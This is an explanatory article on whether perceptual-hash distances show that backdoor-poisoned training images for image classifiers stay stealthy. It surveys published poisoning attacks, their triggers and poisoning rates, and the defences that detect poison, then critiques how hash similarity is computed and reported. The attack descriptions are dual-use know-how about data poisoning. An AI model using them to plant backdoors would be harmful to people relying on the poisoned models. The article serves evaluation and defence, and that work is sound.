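# Perceptual hashing as a measure of whether poisoned images still look like the clean ones

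## Backdoor poisoning and what it means for a poisoned image to be stealthy

A perceptual hash is a short string of bits computed from an image so that similar images get similar strings. People usually use it to find copies and near-copies of a picture in a large collection. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers also use it as evidence that a tampered image still looks like the original.

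A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model so that inputs carrying a particular pattern get the output the attacker chose, while all other inputs get the ordinary one. An attacker who controls the training process or can edit the finished model has several ways to do this. Backdoor poisoning requires less access, because the attacker only needs to slip altered images into the data that someone else will use to train the model.

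Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, used a public set of German traffic signs, with colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in 43 classes. In one test, the attacker adds a faint pattern to pictures of No Entry signs, changing no pixel by more than 10 levels out of 255, then relabels them Ahead Only and mixes them into the training set. Training then proceeds as usual. The attacker knew neither the training data nor the model, and added 6,000 altered pictures to some 212,000 clean ones (a ratio of 2.8 per cent). Averaged over this and four other pairs of signs, the classifiers put about 91 per cent of the test pictures with the pattern into the attacker's class, while accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell by about 0.3 of a percentage point.

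Such a small share can be enough because the pattern is easier to learn than the signs are. In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tracked the training error separately on clean and poisoned images. In most cases, it fell faster on the poisoned ones. They suggest that a network first learns the simple link from pattern to class and only later the harder links from objects to classes. When the pattern was a small patch, however, the network eventually learned the backdoor, but more slowly than it learned the ordinary classes.

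Checking a model's accuracy on held-out images does not usually reveal a backdoor, because those images are clean. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed this with American traffic signs and a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. Their backdoored model averaged 89.3 per cent accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0 per cent for a clean model, and it classified 90.3 per cent of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. A Post-it is easy to see, though, and much later work has tried to design patterns that people will not notice.

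The trigger is the pattern or alteration that activates the backdoor. It can be an object in the scene, but published triggers also include faint noise over the whole picture, a slight warping of its shapes and an Instagram-style colour filter.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training images that the attacker has altered. Wu and colleagues compared attacks at five rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training images of animals and vehicles, those rates correspond to between 50 and 5,000 poisoned images. Not every paper divides by the size of the whole training set. Liao and colleagues added their poisoned images to the clean ones, and their highest rate, 4.7 per cent, is 10,000 poisoned images divided by about 212,000 clean ones. Dividing by the combined total would give 4.5 per cent.

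The attack success rate and clean accuracy describe whether the attack worked. The first is the share of test images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class, and the second is the model's accuracy on images without the trigger. Neither measures stealth, but a stealth claim means little without the success rate, because an alteration can be invisible but too faint for the model to learn. For this reason, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* against presenting a failed backdoor that leaves little trace as a stealthy one.

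Then there is the label. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, describe both ways of handling it in one notation, with a function G_x that alters the image x and a function G_y that sets its label y. In dirty-label poisoning G_y(y) = t, where t is the class the attacker is aiming for, so the No Entry sign gets the label Ahead Only. In clean-label poisoning G_y(y) = y: the attacker alters the picture and leaves its true label alone. (Wu and colleagues write "label-inconsistent" and "label-consistent" for the same distinction.)

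A wrong label can give away a poisoned image, and no measure of image similarity can detect it. If a No Entry sign is labeled Ahead Only, anyone who reads the label next to the picture can see the error, however faint the trigger. The mismatch is more obvious when the poisoned image better preserves the look of the original. Clean-label poisoning removes the mismatch but often alters the image more. In Tajalli and colleagues' comparison, clean-label attacks as a group changed the image most.

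### Three claims under one word

Most papers on these attacks claim or assume that the altered images are stealthy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) rebuilt 20 attacks to check this, and they observe in *Hide and Seek* that attack papers have rarely measured stealth. Part of the problem is that "stealthy" covers at least three claims, each about a different inspector.

One claim is that a person who sees the original beside the poisoned image notices no difference. Liu and colleagues call this invisibility. It is the hardest visual test to pass, because the viewer can compare the two images patch by patch. The few people who can run it are the owner of the original data set, the attacker, and a researcher who has made the poisoned images for a study. An owner who still has the originals hardly needs it, because subtracting one file from the other reveals even a change of a single level in a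 single pixel, which no eye would catch.

A weaker claim is that a person who sees only the poisoned image finds it natural, which Liu and colleagues call visual benignness. Some inspectors know other images from the same collection, like a curator who has looked through thousands of traffic signs but never saw this one before the attacker altered it. Others have nothing to compare the image with, like someone who downloads a trained model and looks over images from an unfamiliar source. Inspection without the original is probably the common case, because a team that gathers pictures from the web or buys them from a contractor receives only the poisoned version. Inspection can also miss the poisoned images entirely when the poisoning rate is low. At 1 per cent, a curator who looks at 100 images picked at random has a better than one in three chance of seeing no poisoned image.

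An invisible change leaves a poisoned image looking as natural as the original, because nobody can tell the two apart. But a visible change can also look natural. A colour filter is obvious beside the unfiltered picture, yet the filtered picture can pass for an ordinary snapshot when seen alone. Liu and colleagues' participants marked one such filter as different in 98.6 per cent of pairs, but as suspicious in only 33 to 39 per cent of cases when they saw the filtered image without its original.

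The remaining claim is that software does not flag the poison. Wu and colleagues sort the defences by stage, which determines who can run them. Whoever assembles the training set can screen it before training starts. Whoever trains the model can watch for images that the network learns suspiciously fast. A customer who receives the finished model can examine its weights, usually with the help of a small set of clean images, and the operator of a deployed system can screen each incoming image.

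Most of this software never compares an image with its original, because the person running it does not have the original. Much of it looks inside the model for effects of the poison, such as images with the same label falling into two separate clusters in the network's internal features, or a few channels having an unusually strong influence on the output. A trigger that no one can see may leave an obvious trace there. Tajalli and colleagues therefore distinguish the traces that an attack leaves in the image, in the model's features and in its parameters, and they found that a small trace in one place does not imply a small one in another. They argue that no one can fully observe stealthiness, because no finite set of checks covers every way of finding a backdoor. Their own measurements also use information that a defender may lack, since someone auditing a stranger's model does not know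 what the trigger is, as the researcher who planted it does.

A stealth claim should also specify which images the inspector sees. Some attacks put a weaker trigger in the training images than the one they later use to activate the backdoor. In that case, a measurement on the training images helps indicate whether a curator might notice the trigger, but not whether someone watching the deployed system's camera feed might.

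### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Liu and colleagues scored their images with 24 numerical measures, including perceptual hashes. Three of the others are widely used to measure image similarity and are the natural comparison for the hash. Like the hash distance (the number of bits in which two hashes differ), all three require both the clean image and the poisoned one.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a measure of pixel error. Take the difference between the two images at every pixel, square it, and average the squares to get the mean squared error, MSE. Then

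PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

in decibels, where MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, 255 in ordinary 8-bit images. Higher means closer, and two identical images have an infinite PSNR. The simpler of Liao and colleagues' two triggers, for instance, raises one pixel in four by 10 levels, so the MSE is 100/4 = 25 and the PSNR about 34.2; Liu and colleagues measured 34.25 on their own version of it. The formula takes no account of where the error lies or how it is spread. One pixel in a hundred changed by 50 levels gives an MSE of 25 as well.

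The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images window by window on brightness, contrast and the local pattern of light and dark, and averages the results. Identical images score 1, and lower scores mean less similar structure. SSIM is meant to imitate human vision, which tends to notice damage to edges and textures more readily than a slight, even shift in brightness.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a neural network already trained on images and measures how far apart the network's internal features are. Its designers weighted those features so that the score would match people's judgments of which images look alike. Identical images score 0 and less similar images score higher, so LPIPS is a distance despite its name.

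### From close hashes to unnoticed poison

To show that an attack is stealthy, an author can hash each clean image and its poisoned version and count the bits that differ. If very few differ, the author can infer that the images look alike and therefore that the poison will go unnoticed.

Liao and colleagues come close to arguing this way. They concede that stealthiness is difficult to quantify. They write that their perturbations are likely invisible to the eye but should preferably evade machine detection too, so they turn to perceptual hashing. The hash similarity is above 99 per cent for both of their triggers, and they conclude that the content of the original image is largely preserved. They therefore introduce the hash as a test of machine detection but use it to support a claim about image content, without explaining how the two are connected.

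Inferring visual likeness from hash distance assumes that the hash tracks human perception. Its bits must change when a person would see a change in the image, and more bits must change when the person would see a bigger one.

Arguing that a poisoned image will go unnoticed because it looks like the clean one assumes that whoever or whatever checks the data goes by the look of the image, and not by its label or by what happens inside the model after training. Wu and colleagues make this inference without using a hash. Under the heading of stealthiness, they compare poisoned and clean images on a range of image-quality scores, find small differences in most cases, and conclude that most of the attacks are stealthy. Replacing the hash with a measure that tracks human vision perfectly would therefore establish whether the images look alike, but not whether the poisoned ones would go unnoticed.

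## How a perceptual hash is computed

Whether a hash distance can measure visual likeness depends on what the bits record. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 or SHA-1 also reduces a file to a short string, but people use it to check that two files are identical. Monga (2005) points out that changing a single bit of the input changes the output dramatically. This avalanche effect is useful for a program file, where one wrong bit can matter, but it makes the hash useless for recognising photographs. Saving a picture again as a smaller JPEG changes most of the file, and therefore its MD5 hash, although the picture looks the same.

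*Implementation and Benchmarking of Perceptual Image Hash Functions* (Zauner, 2010) lists four properties of an ideal perceptual hash. Every possible bit string should occur about equally often, and knowing the hash of one image should not help predict the hash of a different-looking one. The probability of getting the same hash should be near 1 for two images that look alike and near 0 for two that look different. The last two properties conflict in practice, because a coarser summary of the picture lets more altered copies match their original but also lets more unrelated pictures match it.

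Zauner also distinguishes modifications, which preserve an image's essential content, from manipulations, which change it. A good hash should match an image to its modified versions but not to its manipulated ones. A backdoor trigger fits neither category well, since it can preserve what the picture shows but change what a model learns from it.

### Four ways to get 64 bits

The hashes known as aHash, dHash, pHash and wHash share most of their steps. The program first converts the image to greyscale, usually by adding 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. Any colour change that leaves this sum unchanged is lost. The program then shrinks the image to a small grid in which each cell is roughly an average of the pixels it replaces, so fine detail mostly cancels out. Finally, it derives 64 numbers or pairs of numbers from the grid and uses a simple comparison to turn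 each into a 1 or a 0.

aHash (average hash) uses an 8 by 8 grid. The program takes the mean of the 64 grey values and writes a 1 for each cell brighter than the mean. The result is a crude map of light and dark areas.

For dHash (difference hash) the grid is nine cells wide and eight high. The program compares each cell with its right-hand neighbour, which gives eight comparisons per row and 64 in all. Brightening a picture evenly leaves most dHash bits unchanged, which is partly why a guide by the software vendor Mixpeek recommends the method. The same is true of aHash as long as few pixels reach pure white, because the mean rises along with the cells.

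The name pHash is just short for "perceptual hash". The usual grid is 32 by 32, and the program rewrites it as a sum of wave patterns with the discrete cosine transform (DCT). For a single row of N grey values, x[0] to x[N − 1], Zauner gives the transform as

X[n] = √(2/N) · Σ x[m] · cos((2m + 1)nπ / 2N),

where the sum runs over m from 0 to N − 1. The coefficient X[n] measures how strongly the row resembles a cosine wave with n half-cycles from one end to the other. For n = 0 the wave is flat, so X[0] is proportional to the average brightness; it is the constant coefficient. X[1] is large when one end of the row is much brighter than the other, and X[31] is large when the brightness alternates from cell to cell.

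For a whole picture, the program transforms every row and then every column of the results. In matrix form this is M · I · Mᵀ, where I is the 32 by 32 image and M holds the cosines with their scaling factor. The output is also 32 by 32, with the smoothest patterns in the top left corner. Most of the information in a photograph sits near that corner, which is also why JPEG compression works, and Zauner notes that these coefficients are mostly stable when someone processes the image. So pHash uses an 8 by 8 block of them and drops the other 960. The finest wave in the block completes about four cycles across the picture. The program then finds the median of the 64 coefficients and writes a 1 for each coefficient above it.

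Finally, wHash replaces the cosines with wavelets, which are localised patterns. With the simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, each step turns every block of 2 by 2 pixels into one average and three differences. The program repeats the step on the averages until an 8 by 8 grid remains, then compares each value in the grid with their median. Each value is the average of a block of the image, so wHash in this form is close to aHash with a median in place of the mean.

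### How far a value sits from its threshold

A row of four cells is enough to show how the bits behave. Let the grey values be 130, 60, 50 and 82. Their mean is 80.5, so the aHash is 1001. With a 1 wherever the right-hand cell is brighter, the dHash is 001. Averaging the cells in pairs gives 95 and 66, with a median of 80.5, so the wHash is 10. For pHash, keep all four coefficients:

- X[0] = 0.707 × (130 + 60 + 50 + 82) = 227.7
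- X[1] = 0.707 × (0.924 × 130 + 0.383 × 60 − 0.383 × 50 − 0.924 × 82) = 34.1
- X[2] = 0.707 × 0.707 × (130 − 60 − 50 + 82) = 51.0
- X[3] = 0.707 × (0.383 × 130 − 0.924 × 60 + 0.924 × 50 − 0.383 × 82) = 6.5

The median lies halfway between 34.1 and 51.0, at 42.5, and the pHash is 1010. Now darken the last cell step by step:

| Last cell | aHash | dHash | wHash | pHash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (original) | 1001 | 001 | 10 | 1010 |
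| 78 | 1000 | 001 | 10 | 1010 |
| 68 | 1000 | 001 | 10 | 1010 |
| 66 | 1000 | 001 | 10 | 1100 |

The last cell started only 1.5 levels above the mean, so darkening it by 4 levels flipped its aHash bit. The pHash stayed the same through 14 levels of darkening, although every coefficient was changing. At 16 levels, X[1] had risen to 44.5 and X[2] had fallen to 43.0. Each had crossed the median, so two bits flipped at once.

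The margin of a bit is the difference v − T between a value v and its threshold T. If an alteration changes the value by a and the threshold by b, the bit can flip only if a − b has the opposite sign to the margin and is at least as large in magnitude. Similar images get similar hashes because a slight alteration rarely changes many values that much. A hash distance of zero means that no value crossed its threshold, but every pixel may still have changed.

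The effect of changing a pixel also depends on the size of the image. In a 512 by 512 pixel photograph, each aHash cell averages 4,096 pixels, so raising one pixel by 100 levels changes the cell's average by about 0.02. In a 32 by 32 pixel traffic sign, each cell averages only 16 pixels, and the same change raises the average by about 6. A sign this small is already the size of the pHash grid, so the shrinking step removes nothing. Only the choice of coefficients filters out fine detail.

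Margins differ from picture to picture, so the same treatment can change some hashes much more than others. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, recompressed 250,000 Flickr photographs as JPEGs at a low quality setting of 30. The pHash stayed the same in 83.9 per cent of them, but in at least one it changed by 30 of its 64 bits, about as many as differ between two unrelated photographs. The paper does not explain that case, but a nearly blank picture could behave this way, because almost all its coefficients would lie close to the median. McKeown and Buchanan also cite earlier work that found pHash weak on fractal or patterned images, and a hash of block averages weak on plain backgrounds and smooth gradients.

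### Built for finding copies

Large margins help someone looking for copies of a known picture. The open-source pHash library, which shares its name with the hash, includes a DCT image hash that its developers announced in October 2008. The project page, *What is a perceptual hash?*, describes it as fairly robust against blurring, rotation and changes of file format, and suggests uses such as copyright protection and digital forensics. The basic idea is older, as McKeown and Buchanan cite a hash published in 1999 that uses low-frequency content.

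In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, began developing PhotoDNA to find known images of child sexual abuse. An online service hashes each upload and checks the hash against a database of hashes of known images, so nobody has to share the images themselves. McKeown and Buchanan call PhotoDNA the de facto standard for this work, but they could not test it because Microsoft restricts access.

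Programmers learned aHash and dHash largely from posts on the blog Hacker Factor. Many people now compute all four hashes with ImageHash, a free Python library. According to *ImageHash* on PyPI, the Python package index, version 1.0 had aHash, dHash and pHash, and version 2.0 added wHash. Facebook later built PDQ, a descendant of pHash with 256 bits and a more careful shrinking step, to cut accidental matches in very large collections. In 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, which computes 96 bits with a trained neural network. Apple planned to use it to check customers' photographs on their own devices, but dropped the plan in 2022 after privacy objections.

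All these projects were meant to recognise a picture after someone had resized, recompressed or lightly edited it. According to the pHash library's *Development Guide*, a perceptual hash is mainly for detecting duplicates of the same file and probably cannot even match two different photographs of one person. The user picks a distance below which two files count as the same.

A perceptual hash is designed so that faint noise and compression damage don't change its bits. A faint trigger often resembles both, so a small hash distance is expected whether or not a person could see the difference. The distance is therefore weak evidence that a trigger is stealthy.

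The hash can also change when a person would hardly notice a difference. Mirroring a photograph left to right reverses the sign of every coefficient with an odd number of horizontal half-cycles, which is half of the 64. Because the median is usually close to zero, about half the bits flip. When McKeown and Buchanan mirrored their photographs, the pHash of the mirrored version was on average as far from the original's as an unrelated picture's would be.

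### Unrelated pictures still agree on half their bits

The hashes of two unrelated pictures match at each bit about half the time, so two unrelated 64-bit hashes differ in about 32 bits. If the bits were fully independent, the standard deviation would be √(64 × ½ × ½) = 4 bits, and about 95 per cent of unrelated pairs would differ in 24 to 40 bits.

Papers often turn the distance into a hash similarity, one minus the distance divided by the length. On that scale an unrelated picture scores about 50 per cent, so in effect the scale runs from 50 to 100. A similarity of 90 per cent may sound like a loss of one tenth, but it corresponds to 6.4 bits, a fifth of the way to a completely different picture. (Scores well below 50 are possible. A photographic negative reverses nearly every comparison in an aHash and scores close to zero.)

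McKeown and Buchanan measured this on the million photographs in the Flickr collection. They compared each with 50 others chosen at random, for about 50 million pairs. The table gives their results as a percentage of each hash's length. The last column is the spread that independent bits would produce.

| Hash | Bits | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation of independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
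| pHash | 64 | 49.0 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| wHash | 64 | 48.5 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| PDQ | 256 | 50.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| NeuralHash | 96 | 49.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |

The averages are all close to half. The pHash spread nearly matches that of coin tosses, but the wHash spread is twice as wide. Neighbouring areas of a photograph tend to be light or dark together, so neighbouring wHash bits tend to agree, and the 64 bits spread about as widely as 16 independent ones would. In one case, 5,527 different photographs had the same wHash, and some unrelated pairs differed in every bit. For pHash, the closest pair differed in 6 bits and the farthest in 54. Two unrelated hashes would almost never fall within 6 bits of each other by chance, even in 50 million tries. The researchers had removed only exact duplicate files, so the closest pair may well have been two versions of one picture, or two pictures with nearly the same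 layout.

Similar subject matter does not by itself bring the hashes closer. Zauner tested the pHash library's DCT hash on 45 varied pictures and on 45 pictures consisting mainly of ducks on water. The mean distance between hashes was 50.1 per cent for the varied set and 49.6 per cent for the duck set.

A shared layout can make unrelated images score as more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around all their photographs, the mean pHash distance between different ones fell to 42.8 per cent, a similarity score of about 57. Unrelated images in a data set of tightly cropped, centred traffic signs could plausibly have raised scores too. Hashing random pairs of clean images from the data set would show how high those scores are.

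### Why pHash distances come in even numbers

Exactly half of any 64 different numbers exceed their median, so every pHash with a true median threshold has 32 ones and 32 zeros, unless some coefficients are tied at the median.

Suppose two such hashes have k ones in the same places. Each then has 32 − k ones where the other has a zero, and the distance is

2 × (32 − k) = 64 − 2k,

which is always even. The smallest distance other than zero is 2 bits, and the highest similarity short of 100 per cent is 96.9. No single pair of images can score 98 or 99, although an average over many pairs can. The argument does not need the number 32, because any threshold that gives both hashes the same number of ones makes the distance even.

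Published measurements fit the even distances expected from a median threshold. ImageHash, the library that McKeown and Buchanan used for pHash and wHash, sets both thresholds at the median, and every median, minimum and maximum distance they report for these two hashes corresponds to an even number of bits. The same is true of PDQ, but NeuralHash, which does not use a median, has some odd distances. Zauner's figures for the DCT hash show the same pattern of even distances, and he remarks that certain distances, such as 0.469 (30 bits) and 0.531 (34 bits), occur very often. If the hashes were random strings with 32 ones each, distances of 30, 32 and 34 bits would together account for about 55 per cent of pairs.

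The JPEG test is a sharper check. The mean pHash distance after compression was 0.0053 of the hash length, or about a third of a bit. Only 16.1 per cent of the hashes changed, so those that did changed by an average of 2.1 bits, which is only possible if nearly all of them changed by exactly 2.

With aHash the number of ones varies, because any number of cells can be brighter than the mean, and odd distances are common. The two strings compared in the PyPI example, ffd7918181c9ffff and 9f172786e71f1e00, contain 41 and 32 ones and differ in 33 bits. The same page later gives the first string as the output of pHash, which is almost certainly a copying error, since a pHash from this library should have 32 ones.

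Ties do happen in artificial images. In a logo with perfect left-right symmetry, every coefficient with an odd number of horizontal half-cycles is zero. These make up half of the coefficients, so the median will often be zero too, and rounding errors can then determine many of the bits. In an image of a single flat colour, every coefficient except the constant one is zero. An odd pHash distance is therefore a reason to look for ties or to check which program the researcher used.

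### One name, several programs

Different programs compute "pHash" differently. Zauner documents the original library, which blurs the image with a 7 by 7 averaging filter before shrinking it, skips the lowest-frequency row and column of coefficients, and uses the median. ImageHash doesn't blur the image and starts its block at the constant coefficient. A Haskell version on Hackage credits Zauner's thesis and uses the same filter, but starts its block where ImageHash does. Docs.rs' *imageproc 0.27.0*, written in Rust, skips the lowest-frequency row and column but uses the mean instead of the median. MetaCPAN's *Image::PHash*, a Perl package, also uses the mean by default, and its documentation recommends a different choice of coefficients over the default 8 by 8 square.

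| Program | Before the DCT | Coefficients kept | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| pHash library (C++) | 7 × 7 filter, then 32 × 32 | rows and columns 1–8 | median |
| ImageHash (Python) | 32 × 32 | rows and columns 0–7 | median |
| Haskell version | 7 × 7 filter, then 32 × 32 | rows and columns 0–7 | median |
| imageproc (Rust) | 32 × 32 | rows and columns 1–8 | mean |
| Image::PHash (Perl), default | 32 × 32 | rows and columns 0–7 | average |

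The choice of threshold has the clearest effect. Using a mean does not fix the number of ones in the hash, so odd distances become possible. If a program also includes the constant coefficient in the mean, the threshold rises with the brightness of the picture, because that coefficient is usually far larger than the others.

When the threshold is the median, keeping the constant coefficient mostly wastes a bit, because in any ordinary photograph that coefficient lies above the median and its bit is 1. The other 63 bits then contain 31 ones, so two random hashes differ in 31.5 of their 64 bits on average, or 49.2 per cent. This probably explains most of the gap between 50 per cent and the 49.0 per cent that McKeown and Buchanan measured with ImageHash.

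The averaging filter blurs over a width of 7 pixels, which is negligible on a large photograph. On a 32 by 32 traffic sign, the blur covers more than a fifth of the width and shrinks the finest horizontal or vertical wave in the block to about a seventh of its strength. But it shrinks the trigger's part of that wave and the picture's own part by the same factor and, apart from effects at the edges, doesn't change the sign of any coefficient. Since the median is usually near zero, most bits of the hash should stay the same.

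How a program resizes small images can make more of a difference. ImageHash enlarges a 28 by 28 image to 32 by 32, whereas the Python library DataEval shrinks it to 24 by 24, the largest multiple of 8 that fits. An R function called *phash* resizes by default with the nearest-neighbour method, which copies single pixels instead of averaging them. When it shrinks a large image, an altered pixel is therefore either copied unchanged or dropped.

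Implementations of the other hashes vary too. Before version 3.0, a bug made ImageHash compare vertical neighbours for dHash, so its older dHashes do not match newer ones. In Mixpeek's guide, a 1 means that the left pixel is brighter, but the guide's sample code writes a 1 when the right pixel is brighter. This reversal does not affect the comparison if the same code hashes both images. ImageHash users can also change the hash length, and a longer hash stores more detail. Four differing bits are 6.3 per cent of a 64-bit hash but 1.6 per cent of a 256-bit one, so a count of differing bits means little without the hash length and the name of the program.

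## Measuring poisoned images against their clean originals

To measure how much a trigger changes the hash, a researcher pairs each poisoned image with its original and converts both files to the same format and size. The researcher then picks a hash and its length, counts the bits that differ in each pair, and reports all these counts alongside those for harmless copies and unrelated pictures. A careless choice at some of these steps can change the result more than the trigger does.

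Liao and colleagues took an early measurement of this kind in 2018. They picked 100 test pictures from each of five classes of traffic sign (60 km/h limits, Yield, Stop, No Entry and Keep Right) and compared each picture's pHash before and after adding a trigger. They tested two triggers. A fixed pattern raised one pixel in every block of four by 10 levels out of 255. An adaptive pattern, fitted to each pair of classes using a classifier, changed more pixels but none by more than 6 levels. The average hash similarity was 99.5 per cent for the fixed pattern and 99.1 per cent for the adaptive one.

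They chose these two strengths because the attacks succeeded about equally often at them, which makes the comparison between the patterns fair. But their main success rates for the adaptive pattern, mostly above 90 per cent, come from changes of up to 10 levels. They give no hash similarity for that strength, so their similarity scores can't show how closely the images used in those attacks resemble the clean ones.

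### Pairing the images

The clean image in each pair has to be the exact one that the attacker altered. Training programs often crop, rotate or mirror each image at random as they load it, so hashing the images after that step measures these changes along with the trigger. Mirroring alone changes about 32 of the 64 pHash bits. Mirroring just one image in every hundred pairs would raise the average distance by 0.32 bits, as much as the fixed pattern caused in total.

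The opposite mistake is to leave the trigger out. If a bug does this, the hash similarity is perfect, but a faint trigger that works also gives a nearly perfect similarity, so the score is not enough to detect the bug. One more line of code can check that the pixels in each pair differ.

If an attack uses a weaker trigger for training than for activation, the training images and the activating images need separate measurements. Tajalli and colleagues measured both for Narcissus, a clean-label attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, the hash similarity was 85.6 per cent for the training images and 71.0 per cent for the activating images.

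The number of pairs hashed matters mostly for detecting rare, large distances. Liao and colleagues hashed 500 pairs for each trigger. If none of 500 randomly chosen pairs has a distance above some limit, up to about 0.6 per cent of poisoned images could still exceed it, at 95 per cent confidence, because 0.994 to the power of 500 is about 0.05. That would be 30 images in a set of 5,000, and a curator needs to notice only one to become suspicious. Hashing is fast enough that a researcher can usually hash every pair instead.

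### Format, size and hash length

Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving a poisoned image rounds its values and clips any outside that range. This may weaken a trigger that was stored as decimals in memory. Hashing the saved files is safer, since the victim will load those files.

Both files also need the same format. If the clean image is a PNG, which is lossless, and the poisoned one is a JPEG, the distance includes compression damage unrelated to the trigger. Saving both as JPEGs removes this difference, but the compression may also weaken the trigger. The attack success rate should then come from a model trained on the compressed files, so that both measurements apply to the same poisoned images.

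The size of the images has a larger effect, because the shrinking step of pHash cancels out much of a fine trigger in a large photograph but leaves a 32 by 32 traffic sign unchanged. Images of 28 by 28 pixels, such as MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothes, are smaller than the pHash grid, so most programs enlarge them. This blends neighbouring pixels slightly but has little effect on the hash, because each coefficient measures a wave with a fixed number of half-cycles across the whole picture, and enlargement doesn't change that number. The difference between the two sizes has a modest effect on aHash, because each cell covers about 12 pixels of a 28 by 28 image and 16 of a 32 by 32 one, so a single altered pixel counts about 30 per cent more in the smaller image.

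Tajalli and colleagues used a patch that always covers the same number of pixels. The hash similarity was 97.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, and 99.6 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are larger. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025), a study of poisoning in image search, argues that an attacker can spread the change over more pixels in a larger image, so each pixel needs to change less. A similarity measured on large photographs therefore gives little indication of how the same attack would score on small signs. Enlarging the signs first does not solve this, because the program shrinks them again before hashing.

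The next choice is the hash and its length. Most backdoor papers that use a perceptual hash use 64-bit pHash. In the Python library ImageHash, the 256-bit version uses a 64 by 64 grid and a 16 by 16 block of coefficients. The finest wave in that block has 15 half-cycles across the picture, compared with 7 in the 64-bit version, so the longer hash is a stricter test for triggers with fine detail. An author could also try all four common hashes at several lengths and report only the most flattering result. Choosing the hash and length before looking at the distances avoids this, as does reporting the results for every hash tried.

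### Converting between bits and percentages

Liao and colleagues give the formula for the hash similarity as

similarity = (1 − d / 64) × 100%,

where d is the hash distance. For a hash of L bits, replace 64 with L. To get back to bits, use d = L × (1 − similarity / 100). Their 99.5 per cent thus comes to 0.32 bits on average, and their 99.1 per cent to 0.58 bits.

The formula is simple, but authors have still got into difficulties with it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, used it outside backdoor research. An adversarial example is an image altered to fool a classifier that is already trained, with no poisoning involved. Theirs change something meaningful, such as the thickness of a digit's strokes or the smile on a face. (Their formula marks the altered image's hash with "poi", probably for "poisoned", so they may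 have taken it from a poisoning paper.)

Wang and colleagues report average scores of 9.14 for digits and 18.41 for faces, and they treat lower values as better. These scores make most sense as distances in per cent, which would put the digits at 5.8 bits and the faces at 11.8. Under the formula, images that look alike should score close to 100, and scores this low would mean that nearly every bit had flipped. The scores are also unlikely to be counts of bits, because the faces altered by a comparison method average 39.53, more than the 32 bits expected between unrelated pictures.

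The table and the text give different pHash values for the comparison method on faces. The table gives 39.53, while the text gives 8.32 and reports 39.53 for another measure. The table is probably right, because Wang and colleagues remark that faces scored worse than digits, and digits scored 9.42 with the same method. A reader who relied on the text would conclude that the faces had changed by about 5 bits instead of 25.

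Converting published values to bits puts them on one scale:

| Images | Published value | Bits out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, fixed pattern (Liao and colleagues) | 99.5% similarity | 0.32 |
| Traffic signs, adaptive pattern (Liao and colleagues) | 99.1% similarity | 0.58 |
| Digits, altered strokes (Wang and colleagues) | 9.14, read as % distance | 5.8 |
| Faces, altered features (Wang and colleagues) | 18.41, read as % distance | 11.8 |
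| Tiny-ImageNet, activating images of Narcissus (Tajalli and colleagues) | 71.0% similarity | 18.6 |
| Unrelated pictures | about 50% similarity | about 32 |

The Narcissus row assumes a 64-bit hash.

### What an average of 99.5 per cent leaves open

The average of 0.32 bits does not describe a typical traffic sign, because two hashes always differ by a whole number of bits. When pHash uses a median threshold, that number is also even, apart from ties, so a changed hash differs from the original by at least 2 bits. This means that at most 0.32 / 2 = 16 per cent of the signs' hashes changed, and at least 84 per cent stayed exactly the same. The same calculation gives at least 71 per cent unchanged for the adaptive pattern.

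The average is little help in judging how much each of the remaining signs changed. Over 500 pictures it amounts to 160 changed bits, which could come from 80 signs that changed by a negligible 2 bits each, or from 5 signs that changed by 32 bits each, as much as if the attacker had replaced them with other pictures. For the adaptive pattern the total is 288 bits, which could be 144 signs at 2 bits or 9 signs at 32. The actual changes are probably close to the 2-bit case, because the patterns are so faint, but two averages cannot establish that.

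The comparison between the two patterns also depends on how the changed bits are distributed across the signs. If every changed hash moved by 2 bits, 16 per cent of the signs changed under the fixed pattern and 29 per cent under the adaptive one, a difference far too large to be chance in 500 pictures. If the changes were concentrated in 5 signs under the fixed pattern and 9 under the adaptive one, the difference could easily be chance.

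A short table solves the problem by listing how many pairs had a distance of 0, 2, 4 bits and so on up to the largest. The pairs with the largest distances are worth inspecting by eye to see whether the trigger made a conspicuous change or the picture just had many coefficients close to the median. Results by class are also useful. Liao and colleagues averaged over all five kinds of sign, so a reader cannot tell whether, for example, the plain No Entry signs changed more than the speed limit signs with their digits.

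*SAB* (Xu, Xu and Zhang, 2024) comes closer to this. It presents an attack on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. The trigger is a text string that a neural network hides across the whole picture. The paper compares this attack with two that use visible patches, one a block of 5 by 5 pixels in a corner and the other four blocks of 1 by 2 pixels each. For each attack, it shows the pHash distances between poisoned and clean images as violin plots, where a wider shape means more pairs at that distance.

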